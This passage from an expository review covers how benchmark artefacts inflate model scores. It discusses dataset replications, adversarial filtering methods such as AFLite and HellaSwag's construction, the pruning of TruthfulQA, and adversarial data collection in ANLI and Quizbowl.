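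The ranking of the models hardly changed. For ImageNet, a straight line described the relationship between the two scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

Because the slope is greater than one, better models lost slightly fewer points. The newest models lost the least, whereas they should have lost the most if years of testing on the same photographs had led researchers to choose models that suited only those photographs.

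Much of the drop came from how Recht and colleagues selected the photographs. They had crowd workers choose the images that matched a label, and recorded the share of workers who chose each one. When they built a test set from the images workers chose most often, models scored 2.1 points higher on average than on the original. When they instead tried to match the shares in the original test set, models scored 11.8 points lower. All the images came from the same source and had correct labels.

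This matching was imperfect because a share estimated from about ten workers is noisy. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that the standard way of matching images had biased the comparison. After they measured the shares again and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points, give or take 1.5, remained unexplained. Most of the ImageNet drop is therefore not evidence of a fault in the models.

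Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, rebuilt SQuAD's test set and ran more than 100 published models on it. They used new Wikipedia articles but kept the original instructions and the original pay, which they adjusted for inflation. They made three more test sets the same way from other kinds of text, and answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves.

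| Source of the new passages | Models' average drop in F1 | People's drop in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* articles | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon product reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

On the new Wikipedia questions, the best model stayed in first place, and most others moved only a few places. On the other texts, models with higher SQuAD scores also tended to do better, with each extra point on SQuAD corresponding to 1.02 to 1.36 extra points on the new set. One exception was XLNet, the top model, which lost nearly ten points on newspaper articles, far more than similar models. Differences in the types of answer or reasoning required explained little of the drops, and people did nearly as well on Reddit posts and reviews as on Wikipedia.

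The small drop on Wikipedia makes it unlikely that models had memorised SQuAD's test questions or that researchers had tuned models too closely to them. But it doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a test set built the same way reproduces the same clues. One version of BiDAF scored 77.2 on SQuAD and 76.5 on the rebuilt set. The version that Jia and Liang tested lost more than 40 points when they added their distracting sentences.

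The results on other texts are better evidence that the scores were not mostly due to artefacts. Improvements on SQuAD carried over to product reviews, which should not have happened if models had mainly learned quirks of Wikipedia articles. The improvements could still have come partly from the way workers write questions, which was the same in all four sets. The rebuilt tests therefore support using SQuAD to rank models, at least when the differences between them are large. They are much weaker evidence that a score of 95 means human-level reading, because people scored nearly as well on the new kinds of text and models did not.

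### Newer models

Developers now mostly prompt models instead of fine-tuning them, so BERT's failures in 2019 are weak evidence about a 2026 model. Success on the same tests would also be hard to interpret, because all four challenge sets have been public since 2020 or earlier and a newer model may have seen them in training. BERT got nearly everything on HANS right once it had been trained on similar examples.

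Recent tests that alter existing items show that wording still affects the best models. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed benchmark items in ways that should not affect the answer, such as adding typos, inserting spaces or paraphrasing the question. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful change to individual words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrasing lowered their scores by 0.4 and 5.7 points. A single kind of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its scores might have fallen less with its usual settings.

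These drops are much smaller than those Jia and Liang found, but the two tests measure different things. A typing error makes a question harder to read but doesn't make a clue point to the wrong answer. A model could therefore lose points on *Brittlebench* without using any artefact, or use several artefacts without losing points.

*Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (Yamaguchi, 2026) tested whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. On GSM8K maths problems, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 89% with its own reasoning and 50% when it answered directly. When Yamaguchi replaced its reasoning with the solution to a different problem, it still scored 43%. Yamaguchi describes this as a shortcut, but the model may have solved the problem from the question, which is what GSM8K is meant to test. To detect whether a new model uses dataset artefacts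 as shortcuts, researchers need new items in which a known clue points to the wrong answer, and equally difficult ones in which it points to the right answer.

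## Filtering out the examples a model finds predictable

Adversarial filtering can, in principle, remove artefacts that nobody has noticed, whereas researchers building a challenge set like HANS first have to suspect a particular shortcut. To filter a dataset, researchers train a classifier on part of it, then replace or remove the other items that the classifier predicts too easily, whatever made them predictable. But a classifier can also predict an item because the item is easy, so filtering may remove good questions along with flawed ones.

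### Replacing wrong answers

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced the method when they built *SWAG*, a multiple-choice test of common sense. A model reads a video caption and the start of the next one, then chooses the most likely of four endings. In one item, a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano, and the next caption begins with "She". The right ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and one of the wrong ones is "smiles with someone as the music plays".

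The correct endings came from real captions. Crowd workers might have left clues like SNLI's if they had written the wrong endings, so Zellers and colleagues generated those with a language model, 1,023 for each caption. Generated text can also have telltale features, so they filtered the generated endings in rounds.

1. Give each caption nine of its generated endings, and split the captions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
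2. Train a classifier on the training captions to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. For each test caption, find generated endings that the classifier scores below the real one. Swap two of them for unused endings that it scores higher.
4. Make a new random split and repeat until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.

The classifier combined four small models that used only stylistic features, such as an ending's length, its individual words and the order of its most common words. The researchers chose this restriction so that endings would not be filtered out for being implausible in any context, such as riding a horse using a hose. Over the rounds of filtering, the classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance.

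Crowd workers then compared each real ending with five generated ones. The real ending became the right answer only if they ranked it first or second, which they did 73.7% of the time. The finished dataset had 113,000 questions. People answered 88% of them correctly, and the best models of the time got fewer than 60% right.

### How BERT solved SWAG

BERT soon scored 86.7% on SWAG, almost as high as people did. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) investigated how BERT did this by training and testing it on damaged versions of the questions.

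| What BERT saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Captions and endings | 86.7% |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with the words of each in random order | 60.4% |
| Guessing | 25% |

BERT could therefore answer most of the questions without the preceding context, and even without the word order. It had mainly learned to distinguish human writing from the output of one language model.

The filter's simple classifiers had missed this difference, but a better classifier would not have been enough. When Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering with BERT-Large, the larger version of BERT, its accuracy on endings from SWAG's language model never fell below about 75%. A filter can only choose among the endings it is given, and nearly all of these differed from human writing in ways BERT could detect. When the endings came from OpenAI's first GPT model, BERT's accuracy fell to about chance.

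They therefore built a new dataset, HellaSwag, with GPT writing the endings and BERT-Large filtering them. Besides video captions, it used how-to articles from WikiHow, with two-sentence endings. At first, BERT scored 25.5% on the filtered captions, but people scored only 60%, which suggests that many of the supposedly wrong endings were reasonable. Over several rounds, workers picked out the endings they found realistic, and the researchers replaced them. People's accuracy rose to 94%, but BERT's also rose, to 51.7% on the captions in the final test set.

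The finished dataset had 70,000 questions. On its test set, people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large 47.3%. BERT-Large still did better than every other model, although the filter had targeted it. An older network scored 33.3%, compared with 59% on SWAG.

BERT-Large also did badly on HellaSwag after training on SWAG, scoring 34.6%, although the two tests supposedly measure the same ability. This fits the view that it had learned SWAG rather than common sense, but other differences between the datasets may also have lowered the score. HellaSwag contains only questions that survived a filter based on BERT, and SWAG contains nothing like HellaSwag's WikiHow articles. Training on HellaSwag instead of SWAG lowered BERT's score on SWAG by about 15 points.

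Zellers and colleagues expected HellaSwag to last. They extrapolated from the models they had and estimated that reaching human accuracy through more pretraining alone would take a billion hours on one graphics processor, or more than 100,000 years. They proposed that when models did solve it, researchers should build another version using the best models available at the time.

### HellaSwag since 2019

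Models have now reached human accuracy on HellaSwag. LLM Reference's *HellaSwag* page, which collects published scores, lists 96.4% as the best result with ten worked examples in the prompt. Developers still use the test. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, gives 88.0% for the company's largest model after pretraining alone, with no worked examples. Epoch AI, a research group, includes developers' HellaSwag scores in its index of model capabilities.

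In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 questions in the public validation set. It found utterly implausible wrong endings in 85.1% of them. One such ending is advice to change the colour of a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". Wrong endings contained typos or bad grammar in 68.6% of the questions, and right endings did in 24.1%. In 8.0% of questions, more than one ending fitted. On a sample, Gemini agreed with human checkers about as often as the checkers agreed with each other.

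In 2023, Edwin Chen estimated from 300 questions that 36% of HellaSwag contained errors. The higher figures from Chizhov and colleagues don't mean that most of the answer key is wrong. Gemini rated an ending labelled wrong as the best in only 1.1% of questions. If a wrong ending is nonsensical, the key is still correct, but the question is easy to answer without the context.

When Chizhov and colleagues removed the context from HellaSwag questions, about 68% of models' answers stayed the same. Much of this overlap could occur even if models used the context whenever it was there. Qwen 2.5 32B, for example, scored 92% with the context and 70% without it when it could compare all four endings, so it must have been right both times on at least 62% of the questions. Qwen's 70% without the context is a bigger problem, because it is close to the 74.8% that BERT scored on SWAG from the endings alone.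 Qwen may have seen HellaSwag in training, but models also tended to repeat their wrong answers, which memorising the correct answers would not explain.

HellaSwag used BERT to filter out GPT-written endings that were easy to identify as wrong. A model from 2024 or later can detect faults in GPT's writing that BERT could not, so the filter hid the artefact from one generation of models without removing it.

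### AFLite step by step

Replacing answers requires software that can write plausible new ones, and readers or models may learn to recognise the software's style. AFLite only removes items, so researchers can use it on any labelled dataset. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced the algorithm, and Le Bras and colleagues generalised it and tested it on several tasks.

1. **Features.** Train a model on a small part of the data, such as 10% of SNLI, and set that part aside. Run the model on every other item and record the numbers in its last layer before the output. These numbers are the item's features, and they stay fixed from then on.
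2. **Random partitions.** Split the items at random into a training part of fixed size and a held-out part. Do this many times, typically 64.
3. **Linear classifiers.** For each split, train a simple classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the features, and have it predict the held-out items.
4. **Predictability score.** For each item *i*, calculate *p*(*i*) = correct predictions of *i* while held out / all predictions of *i* while held out.
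5. **Slice removal.** Remove the *k* items with the highest scores, leaving out any whose score is below a threshold τ.
6. **Stopping.** Return to the second step with the remaining items. Stop when fewer than *k* items reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

Suppose an item is held out six times and the classifiers predict its label correctly five times. Its score is 5/6, or 0.83. If the threshold is 0.75, the item is removed this round as long as it is also among the *k* highest-scoring items. An item they predict correctly four times out of six scores 0.67 and stays at least until the next round. For SNLI, Le Bras and colleagues trained each classifier on 50,000 items and removed up to 10,000 per round.

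Only held-out predictions count, because a classifier might get a training item right by memorising it. If it gets a held-out item right, other items in the dataset must contain a similar pattern. Averaging the scores over a set of items *S* gives the classifiers' expected accuracy on new items from that set:

*R*(*S*) = (1 / |*S*|) × Σ *p*(*i*), summed over the items *i* in *S*.

The ideal filter would find the subset of a given minimum size with the lowest *R*. There are too many subsets to check, so AFLite approximates this by removing a batch of the most predictable items and then recalculating every score. Recalculating matters because removing items can create new clues. Gururangan and colleagues gave the example of deleting contradictions that contain "no". When Le Bras and colleagues instead removed SNLI's most predictable items all at once, using a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1%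 on what remained. After full AFLite, it scored 62.6% on a set of the same size.

"Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases" also tests AFLite on artificial data with a planted artefact. The data were points in concentric circles, so no straight line could separate the two classes, and 75% of the points had added features that gave away the class. In the dataset with the widest gap between circles, filtering lowered a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, about chance. A classifier that could draw curved boundaries fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%, so AFLite had removed most of the clue and left the task solvable. With the narrowest gap, however, the curved-boundary classifier fell from 83.8% to 70.7%.

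### WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and colleagues designed AFLite for a larger version of the Winograd Schema Challenge. The original challenge has 273 questions, written by experts, about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large," "it" is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. This one-word change was meant to stop models from relying on word associations. By 2019 models were scoring around 90% on one version of the challenge.

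For WinoGrande, crowd workers wrote about 38,000 pairs of such questions, with a blank in place of the pronoun in the final version. Other workers checked them, leaving 53,000 questions. The researchers used 6,000 to train RoBERTa to produce the features, and AFLite cut the other 47,000 to 12,282. People scored 94.0% on the filtered test set and RoBERTa scored 79.1%.

RoBERTa reached that score by training on 40,938 questions, including those AFLite had removed. When it trained only on the 9,248 filtered questions, it did no better than chance. Yet training on 10,234 questions drawn at random from the larger set was enough for it to score 74.7%. RoBERTa therefore learned a great deal from the removed questions that helped it answer the surviving ones. Either many of the removed questions helped it learn common sense, or the test still contained some of the same artefacts. The filtered questions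 may also have been too hard for a model to learn from in such small numbers.

An example from Sakaguchi and colleagues suggests that the first explanation is at least partly right. In one pair that AFLite flagged, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds them "exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other. They call this an artefact because the positive word always goes with the thing the monkey likes, but a person would work out what "them" refers to in much the same way.

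Filtering also broke up many of the pairs, since AFLite could remove one question and keep the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of questions were left without a partner, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half. Each intact pair is a small contrast set, and a model that ignores the changed word gets only one of the two questions right. Breaking up pairs therefore removed some of the dataset's protection against the clues AFLite was meant to filter out. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* also reports that many of the remaining questions don't meet the rules of the original challenge.

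Scores on WinoGrande have risen more slowly than on HellaSwag. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports 87.5% for GPT-4 and 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports 81.5% for its largest model before further training. Chizhov and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B fell to 49.8% when they hid the sentence and left only the two options. They describe WinoGrande as robust to this test, but the options are usually two names or objects, so a model could hardly have done better without the sentences, whatever artefacts they contain.

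### Scores on filtered benchmarks

Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI three times, each time with features from a different model, then trained and tested several models on the filtered data. As a control, they trained the models on a random sample the size of the smallest filtered set and tested them on ordinary SNLI.

| | Original | Random sample | Filtered with ESIM's features | Filtered with BERT's features | Filtered with RoBERTa's features |
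|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM+ELMo, an older network | 88.7% | 86.0% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypotheses only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 53.6% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| Training pairs | 550,000 | 92,000 | 138,000 | 109,000 | 92,000 |

Less training data explains little of the fall. RoBERTa lost about four points in the control, where it trained on a random sixth of SNLI, and 30 points when trained and tested on the filtered sixth. The hypothesis-only scores fell by more than 23 points, so AFLite removed many of the clues that Gururangan and colleagues had found. The remaining 48.5% is well above the third expected from random guessing, but the filtered data contain many more neutral pairs than contradictions, so some of the difference may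 come from favouring the most common label.

Scores fell on the other datasets too. On QNLI, a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

| Dataset | Model | Original | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | RoBERTa | 92.6% | 62.6% |
| MultiNLI | RoBERTa | 90.3% | 66.2% |
| QNLI | RoBERTa | 93.7% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B7 | 84.4% | 63.5% |

The text of the paper by Le Bras and colleagues gives 66.2% for MultiNLI and 77.7% for QNLI, but the results table has the two labels the other way round. The text is almost certainly right, because if the table were right, RoBERTa would have scored 44.4% on filtered QNLI when it saw only part of each item, which is worse than guessing between two answers.

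For ImageNet, AFLite used features from EfficientNet-B7, a leading image classifier, and kept 40% of the photographs. Those it kept were more varied, and included, for example, a picture of a cocoon among the monarch butterflies. Training on them gave 63.5% accuracy on the ordinary test photographs, while training on a random 40% gave 78.8%, so again most of the fall in accuracy did not come from having less data.

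### Artefacts or difficulty

RoBERTa's 30-point fall on SNLI does not reliably show how much of its original score came from artefacts. AFLite removes the items that classifiers built on RoBERTa's features predict correctly, so RoBERTa is bound to score lower on the rest. Scores would fall even on a dataset with no artefacts if some items were easier than others, because AFLite would remove the easy ones.

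When the filter used RoBERTa's features, RoBERTa lost 30.0 points, less than BERT (34.3) or ESIM+ELMo (36.8). It should have lost the most if the filter had exploited something peculiar to it. Similarly, on ImageNet, EfficientNet-B7 lost 20.9 points to a filter based on its own features, while ResNet-34, an older and smaller network, lost 31.5. The surviving items are therefore hard for many models. This could be because the models all rely on the same artefacts, or because the items are inherently difficult and weaker models suffer more from difficulty.

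The choice of filter still affects comparisons between models. RoBERTa led BERT by 9.6 points when the filter used BERT's features and by 5.6 when it used RoBERTa's. RoBERTa's lead over ESIM+ELMo was about 17 points with either of the other two filters and 11 with its own. Filtering a benchmark with one model's features can therefore make that model look worse relative to other models than a different filter would.

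People's scores, the best check on difficulty in these experiments, fell from 88.1% to 77.8%, so some of the examples AFLite kept are harder for people too, or have the wrong label. Mislabelled examples are likely to survive because AFLite counts a classifier as wrong when it predicts the true label. If 2% of SNLI's 550,000 labels were wrong and all those examples survived, they would make up about 12% of the remaining 92,000.

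People's scores fell much less than RoBERTa's. They scored 4.5 points below it on the original data and 15.2 points above it on the filtered data. Le Bras and colleagues take this as evidence that earlier scores had overstated what models could do. But some of the reversal follows from how the items were selected. AFLite chose items that models get wrong, without using human answers, so models would lose more than people even if both had started out equally able but made different mistakes.

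### Training on what is left

A better test of whether AFLite removes artefacts is to train a model on the filtered data and evaluate it on unfiltered data. Le Bras and colleagues did this with a milder filter that kept 182,000 SNLI pairs. They compared RoBERTa models trained on these pairs, on all of SNLI, and on a random SNLI sample of the same size, averaging five training runs for each. From HANS, they used only the pairs on which its three rules give the wrong answer. They also tested the models on a hand-written diagnostic set and on the altered sentence pairs that Aakanksha Naik and colleagues made.

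| Test | All of SNLI | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, same words | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, unbroken run of words | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, complete grammatical unit | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| Diagnostic set, knowledge of the world | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Diagnostic set, logic | 57.8% | 53.9% | 58.7% |
| Diagnostic set, sentence structure | 72.6% | 71.2% | 69.9% |
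| Diagnostic set, word meanings | 65.7% | 65.6% | 66.5% |
| Altered pairs, reasoning about meaning | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
| Altered pairs, irrelevant additions | 73.5% | 73.0% | 72.0% |
| Altered pairs, typos | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

Filtering raised scores on HANS by 6 to 18 points compared with training on the full dataset. On the other seven tests, the change ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 2.1. Those results are still respectable for training on a third of the data, and a random third did much worse on a few of the tests. But if artefacts had been the main limit on RoBERTa's performance, removing them should have helped on more of the tests.

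Even the HANS gains need some caution. The score for complete grammatical units had a standard deviation of 15.2 points across training runs. Also, a model gets a misleading HANS pair right whenever it gives any answer except "entailment". AFLite had left many neutral pairs in the training data, so RoBERTa may have improved partly by answering "neutral" more often. Its accuracy on the other half of HANS, where the right answer is "entailment", would show whether this happened.

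In another experiment, Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on either all of SNLI or the filtered version, then trained it further on Adversarial NLI, a dataset for which people wrote hypotheses to fool a model. Compared with starting from all of SNLI, starting from the filtered version raised scores on the three parts of Adversarial NLI from 58.5% to 65.1%, 48.3% to 49.1% and 50.1% to 52.8%. They did not repeat these runs with different random seeds, so the two smaller gains could easily be noise.

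The image results are less favourable. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs that standard classifiers tend to get wrong. EfficientNet-B7 scored 10.4% on it after training on the filtered 40% of ImageNet, 8.5% after training on a random 40%, and 20.6% after training on the full dataset. The filtered photographs were somewhat more useful than a random sample of the same size, but training on all of ImageNet produced the best classifier. Le Bras and colleagues point out that RoBERTa had already learned from a large amount of general text before it was trained on SNLI, whereas the image network learned only from ImageNet.

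### Two repairs to TruthfulQA

Researchers can also prune a finished benchmark without training anything on it, as Brown and colleagues did with VSI-Bench. A recent repair to TruthfulQA removed some artefacts and left others. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes how Turner and Kurzeja showed in 2025 that a model could game TruthfulQA's original multiple-choice format with tricks such as picking the odd one out or eliminating options that paraphrased each other. A small classifier that never saw the questions came close to the best scores of the time.

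TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that pairs one right answer with one wrong answer, which left no odd one out to find. Namjoo and colleagues then tested whether the right and wrong answers still differed in style. For each answer in the 790 pairs, they recorded six features:

- the number of negations
- whether the answer began with a negation
- how often it used hedging words
- its length in words
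- the average length of its words
- the variety of its vocabulary.

A simple classifier that saw only these six numbers was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both answers of a pair stayed in the same part of the data, so the classifier could not learn from one answer and be tested on its partner.

Negation was the most useful feature, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without the negation count. This pattern is only partly an artefact, because TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and the truth about a misconception is often that something does not happen. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that wording should not reveal so much about the answers in a general test of truthfulness. Gardner and colleagues made a similar argument about the word "amazing" in film reviews.

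They report most of their results as AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The six features gave 0.715 on TruthfulQA. On HaluEval QA, which pairs accurate answers with invented ones, the same features gave 0.973, mostly because the invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. Janiak and colleagues had noticed this length clue in 2025. HaluBench, a later benchmark, has the same clue because it took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA.

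A dataset can have a low AUC on these features and still contain clues. SNLI's AUC was only 0.591, but models given only its hypotheses label about 70% of pairs correctly.

To clean TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that most reinforced the six clues. They scored each pair *i* as

*b*(*i*) = Σ |β(*f*)| × |Δ(*i*, *f*)|

where Δ(*i*, *f*) is the difference in feature *f* between the pair's right and wrong answers, and β(*f*) is the weight the classifier gives that feature. The sum includes only features on which the pair leans the same way as the dataset as a whole. For example, if right answers usually contain more negations, a pair counts towards the problem only if its own right answer does too. They removed the pair with the highest score, retrained the classifier and repeated this until the AUC was no higher than 0.53. Then they put back any removed pair that did not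 push it above that limit.

This left 476 pairs. They also ran a version of AFLite on the 790 pairs, using features from a general text-embedding model, and compared the results at the same size.

| Method of choosing 476 pairs | Accuracy of the six-feature classifier | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning on the six features | 52.2% | 0.528 |
| AFLite | 58.1% | 0.603 |
| Random choice | 69.2% | 0.715 |

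AFLite went more than halfway towards removing clues that had not been specified in advance. Pruning on the six features did better, but that was almost inevitable because the comparison measures success by those same features. Namjoo and colleagues also call the result unsurprising. AFLite may have removed other clues that their classifier cannot detect, and a fair comparison would need a measure that neither method had used for filtering. People can, however, inspect named features and debate whether a clue such as negation belongs in the test.

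Pruning changed the ranking of 14 open models only modestly. The correlation between their ranks on the 476 pairs and on the full set was 0.915, which is at the low end of the range for random subsets of the same size.

The most direct evidence that the clues mattered comes from a test that reversed them. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new questions on the same kinds of misconception, with false answers that were long, hedged and full of negations, and true answers that were bare positive statements. A second language model and then a person checked which answers were true. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell TruthfulQA's right answers from its wrong ones, using the internal features of nine existing language and embedding models. For each model, they trained one classifier on all 790 pairs and another on the pruned 476.

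Five of the nine classifiers did significantly better on the flipped questions after training on the pruned set. The one based on Llama-3.2-3B rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, and the one based on SmolLM2-1.7B from 42.7% to 63.4%. Random subsets of 476 pairs did not produce these gains, so the gains were not due to the pruned set's smaller size. A language model wrote the answers to another 131 questions after being told to write naturally, without shaping them for or against negation, hedging or length. None of the nine classifiers' scores changed significantly on these questions.

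A score of 26.7% is far below chance, so the classifier trained on the full set was often choosing answers by their style. After pruning, it still did slightly worse than guessing. However, the experiment used classifiers trained on TruthfulQA, and a prompted model may not have learned to prefer negative answers.

Namjoo and colleagues also trained a classifier on the six features alone and tested it on the flipped questions. It scored 0% whether it was trained on the full dataset or the pruned one. The pairs left after pruning still have a slight bias in the original direction, which was enough for a classifier with no other features to learn the same rule.

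## Asking people to write questions that fool a model

Filtering works only on items that already exist. In adversarial data collection, people write new items to try to fool a model, called the adversary model, which answers live. Unlike AFLite, a person can notice what the model gets wrong and write harder items.

### How the writing works

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used the following procedure for natural language inference.

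1. A crowd worker receives a short passage and a label, such as "definitely incorrect", and writes a hypothesis that fits the label.
2. The model labels the pair at once, and the worker sees the probability it gives each label.
3. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round of collection and ten times in later rounds.
4. If the model is wrong, the worker explains why it might have failed, and two other people label the pair. A third person breaks ties, and the researchers discard pairs that remain in dispute.
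5. The worker earns a bonus for each error that the checkers confirm.
6. The researchers train a new model on the data from the round and start again with that model as the adversary.

The researchers choose the passage and the label, so writers can't produce only the items they find easiest. Showing writers the model's answer as they work discourages the routines that filled SNLI with clues. A writer who puts "not" in every false sentence will see the model label those sentences correctly, and will have to try something else. But this works only for clues that the model has learned. Writers have no reason to drop other habits, which can spread through the dataset unnoticed.

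The bonus gives workers a reason to look for harder ideas instead of writing as fast as they can. It depends on the checkers because a bonus alone would also reward bad items, since the easiest way to make a model disagree with the answer key is to supply a wrong or debatable key. Training a new adversary after each round stops writers from using one trick indefinitely. Nie and colleagues also reserved some workers for the test set because Geva and colleagues had shown that models can learn the habits of individual writers.

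### Quiz experts who could see the model's evidence

Writers may find weaknesses faster if they can see why a model answered as it did. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) gave this information to Quizbowl question writers in *Trick Me If You Can*. Each Quizbowl question is a paragraph that begins with obscure clues and ends with an easy one, and teams may interrupt as soon as they know the answer.

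Some clues that are obscure to people are easy for a computer. The word "martensite", for example, appeared only in questions whose answer was steel, so a program could answer from that word alone. Whether this counts as a shortcut is debatable, because a person who knows what martensite is would do the same.

The writers saw the model's top five guesses, the point in the question where it first got the answer right, and the words that influenced it most. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, a writer starts a question about Brahms with a clue that names Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the model answers correctly. Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page, so the writer describes him as an archivist in Vienna instead, and the model changes its answer to Chopin. When the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn" later gives the answer away, the writer translates it into German.

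In this way, 115 writers produced 1,213 questions, 807 of them against a search system that looks for matching text and 406 against a neural network. To check that people could still answer them, Wallace and colleagues read 60 of the new questions and 60 standard ones to experienced players. The players got 89.7% of the new questions right and 84.2% of the standard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also answered the new questions earlier, with 41.6% of the question still unread, compared with 28.3% for the standard ones.

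The models did much worse on the new questions. The accuracy of a neural network that the writers had not been trying to fool fell from 54.1% on ordinary questions to 32.4% on the first batch of new ones. A program from the company Studio Ousia had beaten a team of experts 475 to 200 on ordinary questions, but it lost 300 to 30 to a team of similar strength on questions written to fool the search system.

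These failures had several causes. In a sample of 100 questions, 38% reworded a familiar clue, 25% required several steps of reasoning, and 26% included facts that the models had not seen. The reworded clues are the best evidence of a shortcut, since they suggest that the models had learned a clue's wording rather than its meaning. The unfamiliar facts show only that the models lacked some knowledge. Such facts could mislead the neural network, but the search system mostly ignored them, so questions written against the network did little harm to the search system.

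### The three rounds of Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues collected their dataset, usually called ANLI, in three rounds, using a stronger model each time. In the second and third rounds, they picked the answering model at random from a set of similar RoBERTa models so that writers would not exploit one model's quirks.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | BERT | RoBERTa models | RoBERTa models |
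| Adversary's training data | SNLI and MultiNLI | The same, plus round 1 and the fact-checking dataset FEVER | The same, plus round 2 |
| Passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to articles |
| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Apparent model errors | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Confirmed model errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
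| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The confirmed error rate rose slightly in round 3 because of the new kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell to 6.9%.

The test sets contain only confirmed model errors. In one item, the passage contrasts melee weapons, which people use in hand-to-hand combat, with ranged weapons. The hypothesis is "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The writer meant this to be false, but the model labelled it true. The first two checkers disagreed, and a third sided with the writer.

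Disputes become a bigger problem as models improve. Let *e* be the share of attempts on which the model makes a confirmed error, and *m* the share on which it disagrees with the writer but the checkers do not confirm an error. The share of apparent errors that survive checking is

*e* / (*e* + *m*).

This was 62% in round 1 and 49% in both later rounds. *m* was about 9% in both rounds 2 and 3. If *m* stayed at that level while a better model made confirmed errors on only 1% of attempts, nine in ten apparent errors would fail the check.

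### What the ANLI scores measure

Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on different combinations of data. Guessing would score about 33% on each of ANLI's test sets.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, MultiNLI and FEVER | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 92.7% | 90.6% |
| The same, plus ANLI | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| The same, plus ANLI, hypotheses only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% | 71.4% | 60.2% |

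RoBERTa could score below 33% even if it had learned something about inference, because rounds 2 and 3 contain only pairs that a RoBERTa model got wrong, and a similar model is bound to do badly on them. For the same reason, the BERT model that served as the adversary in round 1 scored exactly zero on that round's test set.

Training on ANLI raised the scores on all three rounds by 20 to 25 points without lowering those on SNLI or MultiNLI. The gain did not come from more data. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of the SNLI and MultiNLI training data with the same amount of ANLI, the round 1 development score rose from 45.1% to 72.6%, while the SNLI and MultiNLI scores changed by half a point or less.

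Adding ANLI to the training data had mixed effects on RoBERTa's scores on the altered sentence pairs by Aakanksha Naik and colleagues. The score rose from 62.1% to 80.6% on questions about numbers and from 81.6% to 85.9% on antonyms. It barely changed on pairs with misleading negation (61.9% to 62.2%) or misleading word overlap (67.9% to 67.4%), two of the best-known clues in NLI datasets. Liu and colleagues found that simple rules can answer most of the number questions, so the gain there is hard to interpret.

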